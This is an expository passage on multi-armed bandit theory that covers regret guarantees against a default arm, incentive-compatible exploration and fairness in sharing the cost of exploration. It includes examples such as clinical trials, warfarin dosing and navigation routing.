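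Bahar and colleagues' faster 2025 algorithm for arms that can be ranked has an incentive-compatible version with the same phase length, but this version needs a default whose reward is uncertain. If everyone knew that the default paid 0, the second person would again refuse a risky arm while a promising one was untried. A learner that never recommends arms it knows to be bad would have to try the promising arms one by one, and could not use them to balance the risky ones.

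### People who don't know their place in the queue

The phases are necessary because each person knows exactly how many people came before them. If people think they are equally likely to be anywhere in the queue, both algorithms for the personal floor are incentive compatible without phases when T is large enough. The learner explores each arm at most once but may recommend it thousands of times afterwards if it is the best, so a recommendation is far more likely to be good advice than an experiment.

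Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration*, build on this idea without assuming, as all the methods above do, that the learner is given people's priors. Those priors may also differ from person to person. Suppose a person thinks they are equally likely to be any of L consecutive people. Their expected gain from taking arm b whenever the learner recommends arm a is the average gain those L people would have had from doing the same. If the learner has low regret over every such stretch, that gain is small, so low regret alone is enough to make people willing, or nearly willing, to follow the advice.

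The person must also think that each arm has at least some probability α of being the best by a clear margin. Otherwise the learner might recommend an arm so rarely that the person could infer little about those recommendations from the learner's average performance. If rewards change over time, the person must believe they change slowly.

The result requires L to grow faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Ramalingam and colleagues roughly describe this as customers knowing their position to within about 500 places. For realistic numbers, the theorem needs far more uncertainty than that. With two arms, a million people, α = 0.1, a margin of 0.2 and the bound's unspecified constant set to 1, someone with no idea of their place might still gain up to 0.09 by disobeying. If they can narrow it down to 100,000 places, the bound rises to 0.95, which is almost no guarantee when rewards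 lie between 0 and 1.

### People with information of their own

All these methods depend on the learner knowing what each person knows. In Chakarov and colleagues' example, regret is linear if about half the people secretly see all the results and the learner may give only advice that everyone would accept.

The learner can avoid this by accepting some refusals. It recommends the second arm now and then, as in the original scheme. People who have seen the results ignore the advice, but the uninformed half follow it, so someone tries the arm before long and regret is sublinear again.

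If every client can see past results, no recommendation from the learner will persuade them to explore. Whenever the first arm's reward is above 0.4, everyone chooses it and nobody ever tries the second. A fiduciary that has to open its records to every client is in this position. Its clients together behave like a greedy learner, so regret is linear.

People who ignore small differences can cause the same failure. In another of Chakarov and colleagues' examples, the first arm pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the second always pays very slightly less than the first arm's mean of 0.5. People who don't care about such a small difference may all take the second arm, whatever the learner recommends. Nobody then finds out whether the first pays 1, and they lose about 0.25 per round on average.

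## How the cost grows as the permitted loss shrinks to zero

The personal floor permits no expected loss compared with the default, and exploration is possible under it only because the learner's prior takes the place of slack. The total floor, by contrast, permits a loss that grows with every round. With 10% slack and a default that cures half its patients, a million patients could have 50,000 fewer recoveries than under the default.

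A fiduciary with no prior might make a firmer promise that, whatever the arms are like, the expected total after T rounds will be at most B below what the default would have earned, where B could be 100 or even 1. The regret this adds depends mainly on whether the learner observes what the arms it didn't choose would have earned.

### When every arm's reward is visible

Someone who owns an index fund can still look up what all the other funds earned. Similarly, a learner who sees every arm's reward can study all the arms while using only the default. Researchers call this problem prediction with expert advice. In each round, the learner divides a weight of 1 among the arms and earns the weighted average of their rewards. An opponent may choose the rewards, so past results need not predict future ones.

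Standard algorithms protect the default poorly even here. Suppose two arms take turns paying 1 and 0, and the default is an equal split between them, which earns 500,000 over a million rounds. A standard algorithm starts with equal weights and shifts some weight to the arm that has just paid, so it earns less than the default when the other arm pays next. If it shifts 0.001 each time, it ends up 500 behind the default. *Regret to the best vs. regret to the average* (Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues, 2008) uses this example and proves that, for a wide class of standard algorithms, the worst-case loss against an equal split multiplied by the worst-case regret against the best arm is at least of order T. Cutting the loss to 1 would therefore make regret linear in T.

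Their algorithm, Phased Aggression, escapes this trade-off. It takes any ordinary algorithm whose regret is at most R and works in phases:

1. It starts by giving the ordinary algorithm a weight of 1/R and the default the rest.
2. When the best arm's total for the current phase is 2R ahead of the default's, it doubles the weight and restarts the ordinary algorithm from scratch.
3. Once the weight reaches 1, it follows the ordinary algorithm to the end.

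In the first phase, the ordinary algorithm has a weight of 1/R and can fall at most R behind the default, so the loss is at most 1. If the phase ends, the best arm is 2R ahead of the default and the ordinary algorithm is within R of the best arm, so the ordinary algorithm is at least R ahead of the default and the gain is at least 1. The next phase can lose 2 after a gain of at least 1, the one after that can lose 4 after a total gain of at least 3, and so on. The total is therefore never more than 1 below the default's, and regret against the best arm is at most 2R(log₂ R + 1).

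The method relies on step 2, where the learner sees that another arm has pulled ahead while giving that arm almost no weight.

Even-Dar and colleagues also give an algorithm without restarts, D-Prod, which treats the default as an extra arm with nearly all the starting weight and adjusts the other arms' weights by how much they beat the default. With ten arms and a million rounds, its bounds are about 1 for the loss against the default and about 7,300 for the regret against the best arm. The regret bound for a standard algorithm that doesn't protect a default is about 1,100. Some increase is unavoidable, because Even-Dar and colleagues also prove that an algorithm with regret of order √T against the best arm must, in the worst case, lose at least order √T against the default.

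Koolen (2013), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier*, found the exact trade-off for two arms, where neither regret guarantee can improve without making the other worse. Over a million rounds, regret is about 400 against each arm if both matter equally. If one arm is the default and the permitted loss against it is only about 1, regret against the other arm rises to about 2,700. Wu and colleagues summarize this line of work, which includes a 2014 paper by Sani, Neu and Lazaric, as showing that regret against a default can be kept constant with essentially no increase in regret against the best arm.

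Koolen proves that a promise of exactly zero loss forces a worst-case regret of T, even though the learner sees the payoffs of both arms. The first time the learner puts any weight on the other arm, that arm may pay 0 while the default pays 1, and the opponent can then keep the learner from ever catching up. Over a million rounds, permitting a total loss of 1 reduces the worst-case regret from 1,000,000 to about 2,700.

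Phased Aggression and D-Prod must be given T in advance. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) presents an algorithm that does not need T, but whose loss against the default can grow like log² T.

### When the learner sees only the arm it chose

A bandit learner gets no evidence about other arms while it uses the default. It has to try them to learn about them, and every trial that turns out worse than the default counts against B.

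Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, shows how much this changes. Here K again includes the default. Let Bᵢ be a bound on the regret against arm i, meaning the most by which the learner's expected total can fall short of using arm i throughout, whatever the means are. Apart from constant factors, a learner can achieve a list of such bounds exactly when

Bᵢ ≥ min{T, Σ T/Bⱼ} for every arm i

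where the sum covers all the other arms. If all the bounds are equal, the condition gives √((K−1)T), the usual order of regret. If the default has a smaller bound B and the others share a larger one, the larger one must be at least (K−1)T/B, which is of order KT/B.

With a million rounds, ten arms and B = 100, KT/B is 100,000, while an unconstrained learner's regret is of order √(KT), or about 3,200. Tightening the guarantee against the default by a factor of 32 weakens the guarantee against the other arms by the same factor. The learner could lose an average of 0.1 per round compared with the best arm. With B = 10, KT/B reaches a million, and the guarantee against the other arms is no better than that of a learner that never explores.

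#### Why each test has to be paid for

The proof uses the same argument as the lower bound for the total floor. Even when the default is best, the learner must test every other arm. Ruling out an advantage of ε takes at least 1/(4ε²) trials, each of which loses ε.

Suppose the learner's regret against each of the other arms is at most R, where B ≤ R ≤ T/8. If one of these arms is better than all the rest by ε = 4R/T, the learner must use it in at least three quarters of the rounds on average, or it would lose more than R. It therefore has to test each of the K−1 other arms for an advantage of that size. Each test loses at least 1/(4ε) = T/(16R), so the tests together lose at least (K−1)T/(16R), which must not exceed B.

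Rearranging gives R ≥ (K−1)T/(16B), so in the example the proof guarantees only that regret against some arm is at least about 5,600. The figure of 100,000 is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate. The published proof has 8 in place of 16, but it appears to leave out a square in the number of trials. Lattimore's upper bound contains a factor of 252, so it does not show that a learner can achieve regrets of 100 and 100,000 at this horizon.

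#### A handicap for every arm except the default

Lattimore's algorithm for reaching the frontier, Unbalanced MOSS, shows where the regret comes from. It scores arms much as UCB does, but subtracts Bᵢ/T from each arm's score. In the example, it subtracts 0.0001 from the default's score and 0.09 from the score of each other arm, whose bound is 90,000. The margin for uncertainty on these other arms also disappears after about 120 trials.

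An arm that is 0.3 better than the default will usually overcome the handicap, and the learner will use it for most of the million rounds. An arm that is 0.05 better usually will not, and the learner loses up to 50,000 by missing it. Most of the regret therefore comes from arms with modest advantages, which the learner cannot confirm within its permitted loss.

The learner can also favour a second arm, but only to a limited extent. If the arms are listed from smallest to largest bound, the k-th bound must be at least (k−1)T/B, so in the example the arm after the default needs a bound of at least 10,000. Lattimore calls the bandit results "elegant, but disappointing". When the learner sees every arm's reward, the bounds can instead follow its prior weights for the arms.

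#### The final total and the path to it

The frontier limits only the total loss after the last round. If the default's mean is 0.5, a final loss of 100 in a million rounds corresponds to slack of 0.02%. Under the total floor, a learner with that much slack could be at most 0.1 behind the default after 1,000 rounds. Lattimore's learner could be 100 behind by then, or further if it later made up the excess with a better arm. Such interim losses matter to a company that has to pay its bills every month.

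When an opponent chooses the rewards, a learner that guarantees to finish no more than B behind the default must not fall more than B behind at any point. Koolen points out, for visible rewards, that a learner further behind could not be sure of catching up, because the opponent could make the default the best arm from then on.

Lattimore also has an algorithm for this adversarial case, with regret of order KT/B times a logarithm. If B is set to αμ0T, this becomes K/(αμ0) times a logarithm. The penalty that Wu and colleagues proved for their adversarial algorithm has (αμ0)² in the denominator, which is far worse when the slack is small. But their algorithm, unlike Lattimore's, stays above the floor in every round.

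### When the slack shrinks as the horizon grows

Under the total floor, the permitted loss B is αμ0T, so KT/B equals K/(αμ0). This is the penalty of Conservative UCB, up to logarithmic factors. For fixed slack, it hardly grows with T because B grows in proportion to T. The table assumes a million rounds, ten arms and a default mean of 0.5, and omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Slack α | Permitted loss after a million rounds | Penalty, K/(αμ0) |
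|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50,000 | 200 |
| 1% | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 20,000 |
| 0.02% | 100 | 100,000 |
| 0.002% | 10 | 1,000,000 |

When the slack is about 0.6%, the penalty from the floor equals the unconstrained regret of about 3,200. The penalty grows as the slack shrinks, so below that level the floor accounts for most of the regret.

Wu and colleagues let α shrink with the horizon T like T^(−a), with a between 0 and 1. The penalty is then of order T^a, which becomes negligible next to √T as T grows if a is below 1/2 and dominates if a is above 1/2. When α is of order 1/T, the permitted loss no longer grows with T and regret can be linear. This is the case for a fiduciary that halves α every time its number of clients doubles, even though α is never zero.

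#### A default that is nearly the best arm

These are worst-case figures, and the penalty can be smaller if the default is nearly optimal. Conservative UCB's bound multiplies 1/(αμ0) by a sum over the other arms of Δ0/max{Δ(i), Δ0 − Δ(i)}, where Δ0 is the default's gap. If the slack is 0.1%, the default's gap is 0.001 and eight arms have gaps of 0.1, each of the eight adds only 0.01 to the sum. The learner soon discards them, and it loses little by using the default in the meantime.

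Wu and colleagues write the default's gap as T^(−b₀) and the smallest gap among the worse arms as T^(−b), and put the penalty at order

T^(a + min{0, b − b₀})

In this example the formula gives 10 instead of 1,000, but it seems to leave out the best arm. That arm's gap is zero, so its term in the sum is 1, and the bound is still at least of order 1/(αμ0). Having many arms matters less when the alternatives are clearly bad, but the learner still has to build up enough surplus to confirm that the best arm is better.

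A learner that never left the default would lose only TΔ0, which here is 1,000 over a million rounds. Lattimore similarly proves that the regret of Unbalanced MOSS is at most of order TΔ0 + B. A very strict promise therefore adds little regret when the default is almost as good as the best arm, because exploring could gain little.

### Defaults that already explore

Lattimore's result assumes that the default is a single arm, but some defaults choose among arms at random. For example, patients at a hospital may see whichever doctor is free, and the doctors may prefer different treatments. If the learner must match the average result of this mixture, following the default provides some trials of every treatment.

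Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) prove in *Best of Both Worlds* that if the default plays every arm with probability at least δ, a bandit learner can keep its expected loss against the default to at most 1, however many rounds T it plays. Its regret against the best arm is of order √T/δ, up to logarithmic factors, even when an opponent chooses the rewards.

Their algorithm was motivated by games. A player who picks rock, paper and scissors with equal probability breaks even on average against anyone, even an opponent who always plays rock. An ordinary learning algorithm would learn to exploit that opponent, but might lose an amount of order √T to a strong one. Their algorithm risks only a constant loss and still wins an amount proportional to T from a fixed weak opponent.

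The algorithm is Phased Aggression with estimates in place of the rewards it does not observe. After each round, it divides the chosen arm's result by the probability of choosing that arm and records zero for the others. If it had a 5% chance of choosing an arm and the result was 1, it records 20. These estimates are right on average but can be very large when the probability is small. Until the learner abandons the default, at least half the weight stays on it, so every arm has a probability of at least δ/2 and no estimate exceeds 2/δ. The phases then work as before, with early leads offsetting losses from later risks.

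#### Why the conflict disappears

When the default is a single arm, every trial of another arm departs from it and may use up some of B. Following a default that is a lottery already produces many trials, and these lose nothing relative to the default.

If the default gives an arm to 1% of a million people, the learner gets 10,000 results without departing from the default. That is enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.01, but a smaller advantage may go unnoticed. Missing an advantage of 0.01 over a million people adds up to a regret of 10,000. If the default gives the arm to a share δ of T people, the same reasoning gives regret of order √(T/δ), and Müller and colleagues prove that no algorithm with constant loss against the default can guarantee a lower order. If the default never used the arm, a permitted loss of 1 would lead to regret of order T, or a million.

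The main upper bound scales with 1/δ and the lower bound with 1/√δ, although a separate algorithm closes this gap when rewards come from fixed distributions. The constants are also large. With three equally likely arms and a million rounds, √T/δ is 3,000, but the explicit bound in the proof is over 100,000.

The algorithm did well over much shorter runs in a three-card version of poker. Müller and colleagues had it play 1,000 rounds against several opponents and repeated each match five times. It did not lose to the safe equilibrium strategy or to an ordinary learning algorithm. Against a player who bluffed whenever they held the lowest card, the equilibrium strategy won nothing. The new algorithm played cautiously at first, then won almost as fast as the ordinary learner, which had lost money early.

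The equilibrium strategy in this game never uses some of the moves, so the algorithm considered only the others. This keeps the guarantee against the default, but the learner can never discover that an excluded move is better. A hospital could apply the method to treatments its doctors already prescribe, but not to a new drug.

A fiduciary also cannot avoid the problem by declaring a lottery its new default. If it has always used one treatment and now gives 1% of a million patients another whose recovery rate is 0.2 lower, 2,000 fewer patients recover than under its old practice. The learner's guarantee does not cover this loss, because it only compares the learner with the lottery. A default that explores helps only if people would really have received it, and in that case some of them were already getting a worse arm than others.

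#### Choosing several arms at once

In many problems the learner chooses a combination of arms. For example, a navigation service picks a route made up of several roads and observes the delay on each one. Researchers call this a combinatorial semi-bandit. A default policy could not sensibly try every route in a large city, but it might use every road.

*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) builds on the result of Müller and colleagues and proves that the default need only use each road with a probability of at least δ. Suppose there are three roads, and the default uses roads 1 and 2 half the time and roads 2 and 3 the other half. The default never takes the route that combines roads 1 and 3, but the learner still gets information about both roads, and therefore about that route.

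Their algorithm, DUET, also mixes a learning algorithm with the default, but it does not need to know T. It sets a budget for the learning algorithm's estimated regret and checks two things after each round:

1. If the estimated regret exceeds the budget, it doubles the budget and starts again with a small weight on the learning algorithm.
2. Otherwise, if the default is behind the best route by more than four times the budget, it doubles the weight.

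Each new budget can add at most a fixed amount to the loss against the default, and the number of budgets grows with log T, so the expected loss grows logarithmically instead of staying constant. In the example with three roads, each with delays between 0 and 1, the expected loss is at most 100 over a million rounds and 140 over a billion.

When an opponent chooses the delays, regret against the best route is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. If the delays come from a fixed distribution and one route is best, regret grows only as a power of log T. Both bounds contain the cube of a logarithmic term, so they are useful only at very long horizons. In the example, that cube is more than 15,000 for a million rounds. The limit on loss relative to the default applies to the expected total, so a single unlucky run can exceed it.

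Hu and colleagues also show that the learner needs a default that explores. They consider two options and a default that always picks the same one, whose loss is constant. If the learner's expected loss relative to this default is at most B, where B is at least 1 and below √T/30, then its regret on some problem is at least T/(330B). Even if B grows like log T, this regret is at least of order T/log T, which is nearly linear.

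## Who bears the cost of exploration

A limit on the total loss, however strict, does not determine who bears it. The personal floor and the per-round floor protect each person separately, but both allow doubtful arms to be assigned by lottery.

### The same total, shared in two ways

Suppose a clinic treats 1,000 patients, and every tenth one comes from an outlying village. The default cures half of all patients and the slack is 10%. The clinic is testing a new treatment that, unknown to it, cures only 10%. It could collect its data in either of two ways:

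- It gives the new treatment to all the villagers and the default to everyone else.
- It gives each patient, villager or not, a 10% chance of the new treatment.

The expected number of recoveries is 460 either way, and the total floor requires 450. Testing on the villagers also meets that floor at every moment, yet only 10 villagers recover, compared with 50 under the default. A sensible learner would drop the treatment well before the hundredth trial, but the total floor would still allow it to test the next treatment on the villagers too.

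With the lottery, every patient has a 46% chance of recovery before the draw, which meets the per-round floor of 45%. About 100 patients still get the new treatment and about 10 of them recover, so outcomes are as unequal as they were without the lottery.

### Whether a fair lottery protects anyone

The best argument for the lottery is that some burdens cannot be divided. A surgeon can't learn about a new operation by performing a small part of it on everyone. If somebody has to go first, equal chances give everyone's interests the same weight and stop the fiduciary from picking the people least likely to complain. Each patient gives up four percentage points of their chance of recovery, whereas each villager would have given up 40.

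The best argument against relying on fair odds is that they would also permit a treatment the clinic already knows never works. Giving every patient a 10% chance of receiving it still meets the per-round floor when that floor allows 10% slack. Fair odds are therefore not enough to make a trial acceptable. There must also be a good reason to include the treatment, and for a one-time patient the reason is usually that including it will help somebody else.

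A fair lottery protects people from being singled out, but not from loss. It protects returning clients better. Someone who faces the same lottery 1,000 times will get the doubtful arm about 100 times, give or take 10, so their good draws make up for the bad ones. A patient who needs only one operation has no later draws to make up for a bad one.

### Envy among returning users

Ben-Porat, Ganfi and Markovetzki (2025), in *Envious Explore and Exploit*, study envy among returning users, defined as the largest difference between any two users' total rewards so far. In their model, each user chooses once a day, as commuters do with a navigation app. An arm's reward changes from day to day but stays the same within a day, so the app can use what it learns from early trips to help users later that day.

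In their example there are two users and two routes, and each route's daily reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The first user of the day gets route 1. If its reward is at least 0.5, the second user gets route 1 too, and otherwise gets route 2. The first user's expected reward is 0.5 and the second user's is 0.625.

Over 1,200 days, the effect depends on who goes first:

- If the same person always goes first, they end up about 150 behind, out of a total of 600 to 750 each.
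- If the order is random each day, the typical difference is about 10. In general it grows with the square root of the number of days.
- If the app can nudge the better-off user to travel earlier, envy stays below a limit that does not depend on the number of days. That limit is of order N/δ for N users, where δ measures how strongly the nudges work.

The bound for nudging assumes that later users can expect at least as much reward as earlier ones. With many users, random order works even better for algorithms that explore at the start of each day and then settle on one arm, because only a few users explore on any given day.

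Envy is a poor measure of harm, though. The person who always goes first gets 0.5 a day on average, the same as route 1 would have given them without the app. Sending both users down route 1 every day would remove all envy, but only by taking away the second user's gain. Ben-Porat and colleagues also designed an algorithm that never lets envy exceed a chosen limit. With uniform rewards and a limit of 1, it keeps almost half of the extra reward that exploration could add.

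### Nash regret: replacing the average

As *Price of Fairness in Bandits* points out, average regret can be asymptotically optimal even if a sizeable share of early users have an expected reward of zero. Barman, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*, therefore replace the average with a geometric mean:

Nash regret = μ* − (m₁ · m₂ · … · m_T)^(1/T)

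Here m₁ is the first person's expected reward, averaged over everything that could happen beforehand, m₂ is the second person's, and so on. The name comes from Nash social welfare, an economic measure based on the product of people's rewards. If two people have expected rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.5 but the geometric mean is 0.3.

Nash regret is a loss per person, so it should be compared with ordinary regret divided by T. No algorithm can guarantee ordinary regret per person below order √(K/T), and Barman and colleagues achieve Nash regret of order √(K log T / T). With ten arms and a million people, these rates are 0.003 and 0.012, ignoring constants. The geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, so Nash regret is at least as large as ordinary regret per person and the same lower bound applies. Their result is therefore within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

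They also show that standard UCB has no meaningful guarantee of this kind. UCB1 starts by trying each arm once in a fixed order, so if one arm always fails, one person has an expected reward of zero. The product of everyone's expected rewards is then zero, however well the other 999,999 people do.

Their algorithm avoids this by choosing arms at random at first, so everyone's expected reward is at least 1/K of the best arm's. It then switches to a version of UCB that uses smaller margins for arms with low averages. According to *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (2025), ordinary UCB also works after a phase of random choice.

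For ten arms and a million people, the first version of Barman and colleagues' algorithm assigns arms at random to about 124,000 people. If nine of the arms were worthless, this random phase alone would lower the geometric mean by a quarter and the ordinary mean by 11%.

Nash regret also gives individuals less weight than its response to zeros suggests. Suppose one person in a million has an expected reward of 0.01 and everyone else has 0.5. That person's low reward reduces the geometric mean by about four parts in a million, which is about four times the reduction in the ordinary mean but still very small.

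The p-mean is an average that gets stricter as p falls. It is the ordinary mean when p is 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and approaches the reward of the worst-off person as p falls towards minus infinity. *p-Mean Regret for Stochastic Bandits* (Krishna, John and colleagues, 2024) proves a regret bound of order √(K/T) for p between 0 and 1, apart from logarithmic factors. For p between −1 and 0, the bound is of order √(K^1.5/T^0.5), which is 0.18 instead of 0.003 in the example. This is only an upper bound, so the true difference may be smaller.

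#### Counting the arms people actually get

Barman and colleagues use each person's expected reward before any draw, so a lottery counts as full protection. Ghosh (2026), in *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, objects that a trial happens only once and treats each patient once, so there are no parallel runs to average over. Ghosh instead takes the geometric mean of the true mean rewards of the arms people actually received.

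Randomising no longer helps a learner that tries an arm with a mean of zero, because a single trial makes the geometric mean zero for that run. Ghosh proves that a learner that tries every arm cannot bring this regret down to zero on every problem with such an arm. If every arm has a positive mean, regret under this stricter measure is again of order √(K log T / T).

But the constants allow a lot of exploration. Ghosh's algorithm uses the arms in strict rotation until one of them has collected 3,780 ln T successes, or about 52,000 when T is a million. With ten arms, the best of which cures 60% of patients, the rotation would last about 870,000 of the million patients.

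### Sharing exploration between groups

The village example raised the question of which group does the exploring. Baek and Farias (2021) show in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* that minimising total regret can place this burden on the group with the worst options.

In their simplest example, groups A and B are equally large. Both can use arm 1, whose mean is 0. Group A can also use arm 2, with a mean of 0.5, and group B can use arm 3, with a mean of 0.7. Rewards have a standard deviation of 1. The learner must try arm 1 to confirm that it is worse, and each trial loses 0.5 in group A and 0.7 in group B. Minimising total regret therefore means testing arm 1 only on group A.

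KL-UCB, a refined version of UCB, does this without being designed to. It tries arm 1 on group A whenever the arm's upper confidence bound rises above 0.5. Each trial pushes the bound back down, so the bound almost never reaches 0.7, the level at which KL-UCB would have to try the arm on group B. Group B still benefits from the information gained on group A. The same thing can happen between separate learners. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (2018) shows that someone who can watch a UCB learner explore can keep their own regret constant.

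Baek and Farias measure each group's gain as the reduction in its regret compared with learning alone. They then choose the division that maximises the product of these gains. This is the Nash bargaining solution, the only one that satisfies four standard axioms of fair agreement. For the example, their formulas give the following long-run regrets, as multiples of ln T.

| How the groups learn | Group A | Group B | Total |
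|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 4.0 | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| Together, with the lowest total regret | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Together, under the bargaining solution | 3.0 | 1.4 | 4.4 |

Minimising total regret leaves group A with no gain from cooperating. Baek and Farias prove that if one group's best arm is worse than every other group's, that group gains nothing from cooperating under any algorithm that minimises long-run regret. Under the bargaining solution, group B does about a quarter of the trials and both groups gain.

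The price of fairness is the share of the total gain that this division gives up, which is one seventh in the example. In a simulation with 3,000 rounds it was 6.5%, and total regret was 4.7% higher than under KL-UCB. In general, the price for G groups is at most

1 − r · (2√G − 1)/G

where r is the smallest gain that any group could get divided by the largest, with no group made worse off than on its own. This allows a price of 74% with 50 groups even if r is 1. On random problems with 50 groups, however, the median was only 1.5%. It was 52% on problems where one group could use every arm and each of the others could use only two.

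Baek and Farias also applied their method to warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose varies up to tenfold between patients. They used records of 5,700 patients, with three dose levels and three racial groups. When total regret was minimized, the groups' gains from learning together were 23.7, 69.2 and 7.6, again as multiples of ln T. With bargaining, the gains were 25.6, 49.4 and 24.6. The gain of the group that gained least more than tripled, while the total fell by 0.8%. These figures are long-run calculations from a model fitted to the records, so they do not show what would happen in a trial of ordinary length.

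The middle group has a reason to object, because its regret rises from 5.6 to 25.4 to relieve the other groups. But that is still far below the 74.8 it would incur by learning alone. The arrangement guarantees that no group does worse than it would alone, and a separate fiduciary for each group could sign such an agreement. It gives no guarantee to individuals within a group.

#### When another group's presence does harm

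Sharing data does not always help. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) shows this with an example of two bridges. The majority, 95% of travellers, can use only the top bridge. Of the minority, 95% can use only the bottom bridge, and the remaining 5% can use either. Only this last group can be sent to the wrong bridge, so all the regret falls on the minority.

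When everyone shares a UCB learner, it has far more data on the top bridge, so its optimism about the less familiar bridge leads it to send travellers with a choice to the bottom one. If the learner serves only the minority, it has more data on the bottom bridge and sends them to the top one.

If the top bridge is better by 1/√T, the minority's regret is constant when it learns alone and of order √T when the majority is present. If the bottom bridge is better, the majority's presence helps by as much. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always match the lower of these two regrets, because the data cannot reliably show which bridge is better.

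The harm in this example is small in absolute terms. With a million travellers, the bridges differ by 0.001 and about 2,500 people have a choice, so the minority can lose at most about 2.5 in total. Baek and Farias note that the effect depends on the gap shrinking as T grows. If the arms stay fixed as T grows, the majority can only help the minority, at least on the scale of log T. A fiduciary with a limited number of clients cannot rely on this help, because the harm comes in the early rounds. Raghavan and colleagues show that the harm nearly disappears when clients are varied enough for a greedy learner to succeed.

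### Clinical trials

The usual ethical condition for a randomised trial is equipoise, which means genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better.

On the narrowest reading, the doctor must have no preference between the treatments. Even the strict duty allows a coin toss when the treatments are tied, but such a tie rarely lasts because a single failure can break it.

In 1987 the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman proposed a more workable standard, clinical equipoise, which requires only that the expert community be divided over which treatment is better. A doctor with a hunch may then enrol patients, and the trial may continue until its results would settle the disagreement. This standard permits more exploration than the strict duty, but it does not permit a treatment that experts agree is worse, even if a UCB learner would try it to gain information.

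*Sham-controlled trials in cardiovascular medicine* (2026) recommends telling patients, before they consent, about the steps in each arm and the uncertainty the trial is meant to resolve. It also calls for an independent committee to monitor safety data while the investigators remain unaware of who received which treatment.

#### What it costs to keep participation worthwhile

Patients may have a preference even when experts are divided, and they can refuse to join a trial. In *Incentivizing Participation in Clinical Trials*, Li and Slivkins (2022) ask how much accuracy a trial loses if every patient must expect to do at least as well by joining as by choosing the treatment that looks best outside it. Patients know the trial's design, but not its results so far or which treatment they receive.

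The trial's aim here is accurate estimates of every treatment, not low regret. With n treatments and T patients, uniform randomisation keeps the mean squared error of each estimate to at most n/T, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. To make participation worthwhile, Li and Slivkins use two stages:

1. A warm-up stage collects some results on every treatment, for example from paid volunteers.
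2. In the main stage, each patient gets a random treatment with probability ε and otherwise the one that did best in the warm-up.

As in hidden exploration, the good choices make up for the random ones. Suppose an old treatment works 60% of the time, and patients think a new one is equally likely to work 40% or 70% of the time. Outside the trial they would choose the old one and expect 0.6. If the trial knew which was better, it could offer an average of 0.65. A random treatment offers 0.575. The largest acceptable ε is therefore

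(0.65 − 0.6) / (0.65 − 0.575) = 2/3

Li and Slivkins define a benchmark as n divided by this ε, which is 3 here. They prove that a trial using half the largest ε can keep its error to at most twice the benchmark divided by the number of main-stage patients. They also prove that no design that ignores main-stage results when assigning treatments can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

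In the example, the guarantee is 6/T for a main stage of T patients, compared with 2/T for a coin toss. Matching the accuracy of a coin-toss trial with 1,000 patients therefore takes 3,000 patients. Accuracy depends on how many people receive each treatment, so if the new treatment is the worse one, 500 patients receive it in either trial. Both trials then lose about 100 recoveries, not counting the warm-up, but the participation requirement spreads that loss over three times as many people.

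How much patients give up by participating depends on what they believed beforehand. If they thought there was only a 10% chance that the new treatment works 70% of the time, the benchmark would rise from 3 to 19. If they thought it equally likely to work 50% or 70% of the time, they would expect both treatments to work 60% of the time. The benchmark would then be 2, the same as for a coin toss, so patients in equipoise give up nothing by participating.

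The warm-up is the weak point because Li and Slivkins' formula requires about 74,000 results per treatment in the main example, although a hundred would usually be enough to tell a 40% rate from a 70% rate. Those results can support a main stage of any length, but the people in the warm-up bear a separate burden.

The guarantee also covers only what patients expect when they join. If the warm-up shows that the new treatment works 40% of the time, one main-stage patient in six still gets it, so their true chance of recovery is about 57%, below the 60% available outside the trial. The organisers would already have strong evidence of this, so they would no longer be in equipoise, and a monitoring committee would have good reason to stop the trial.
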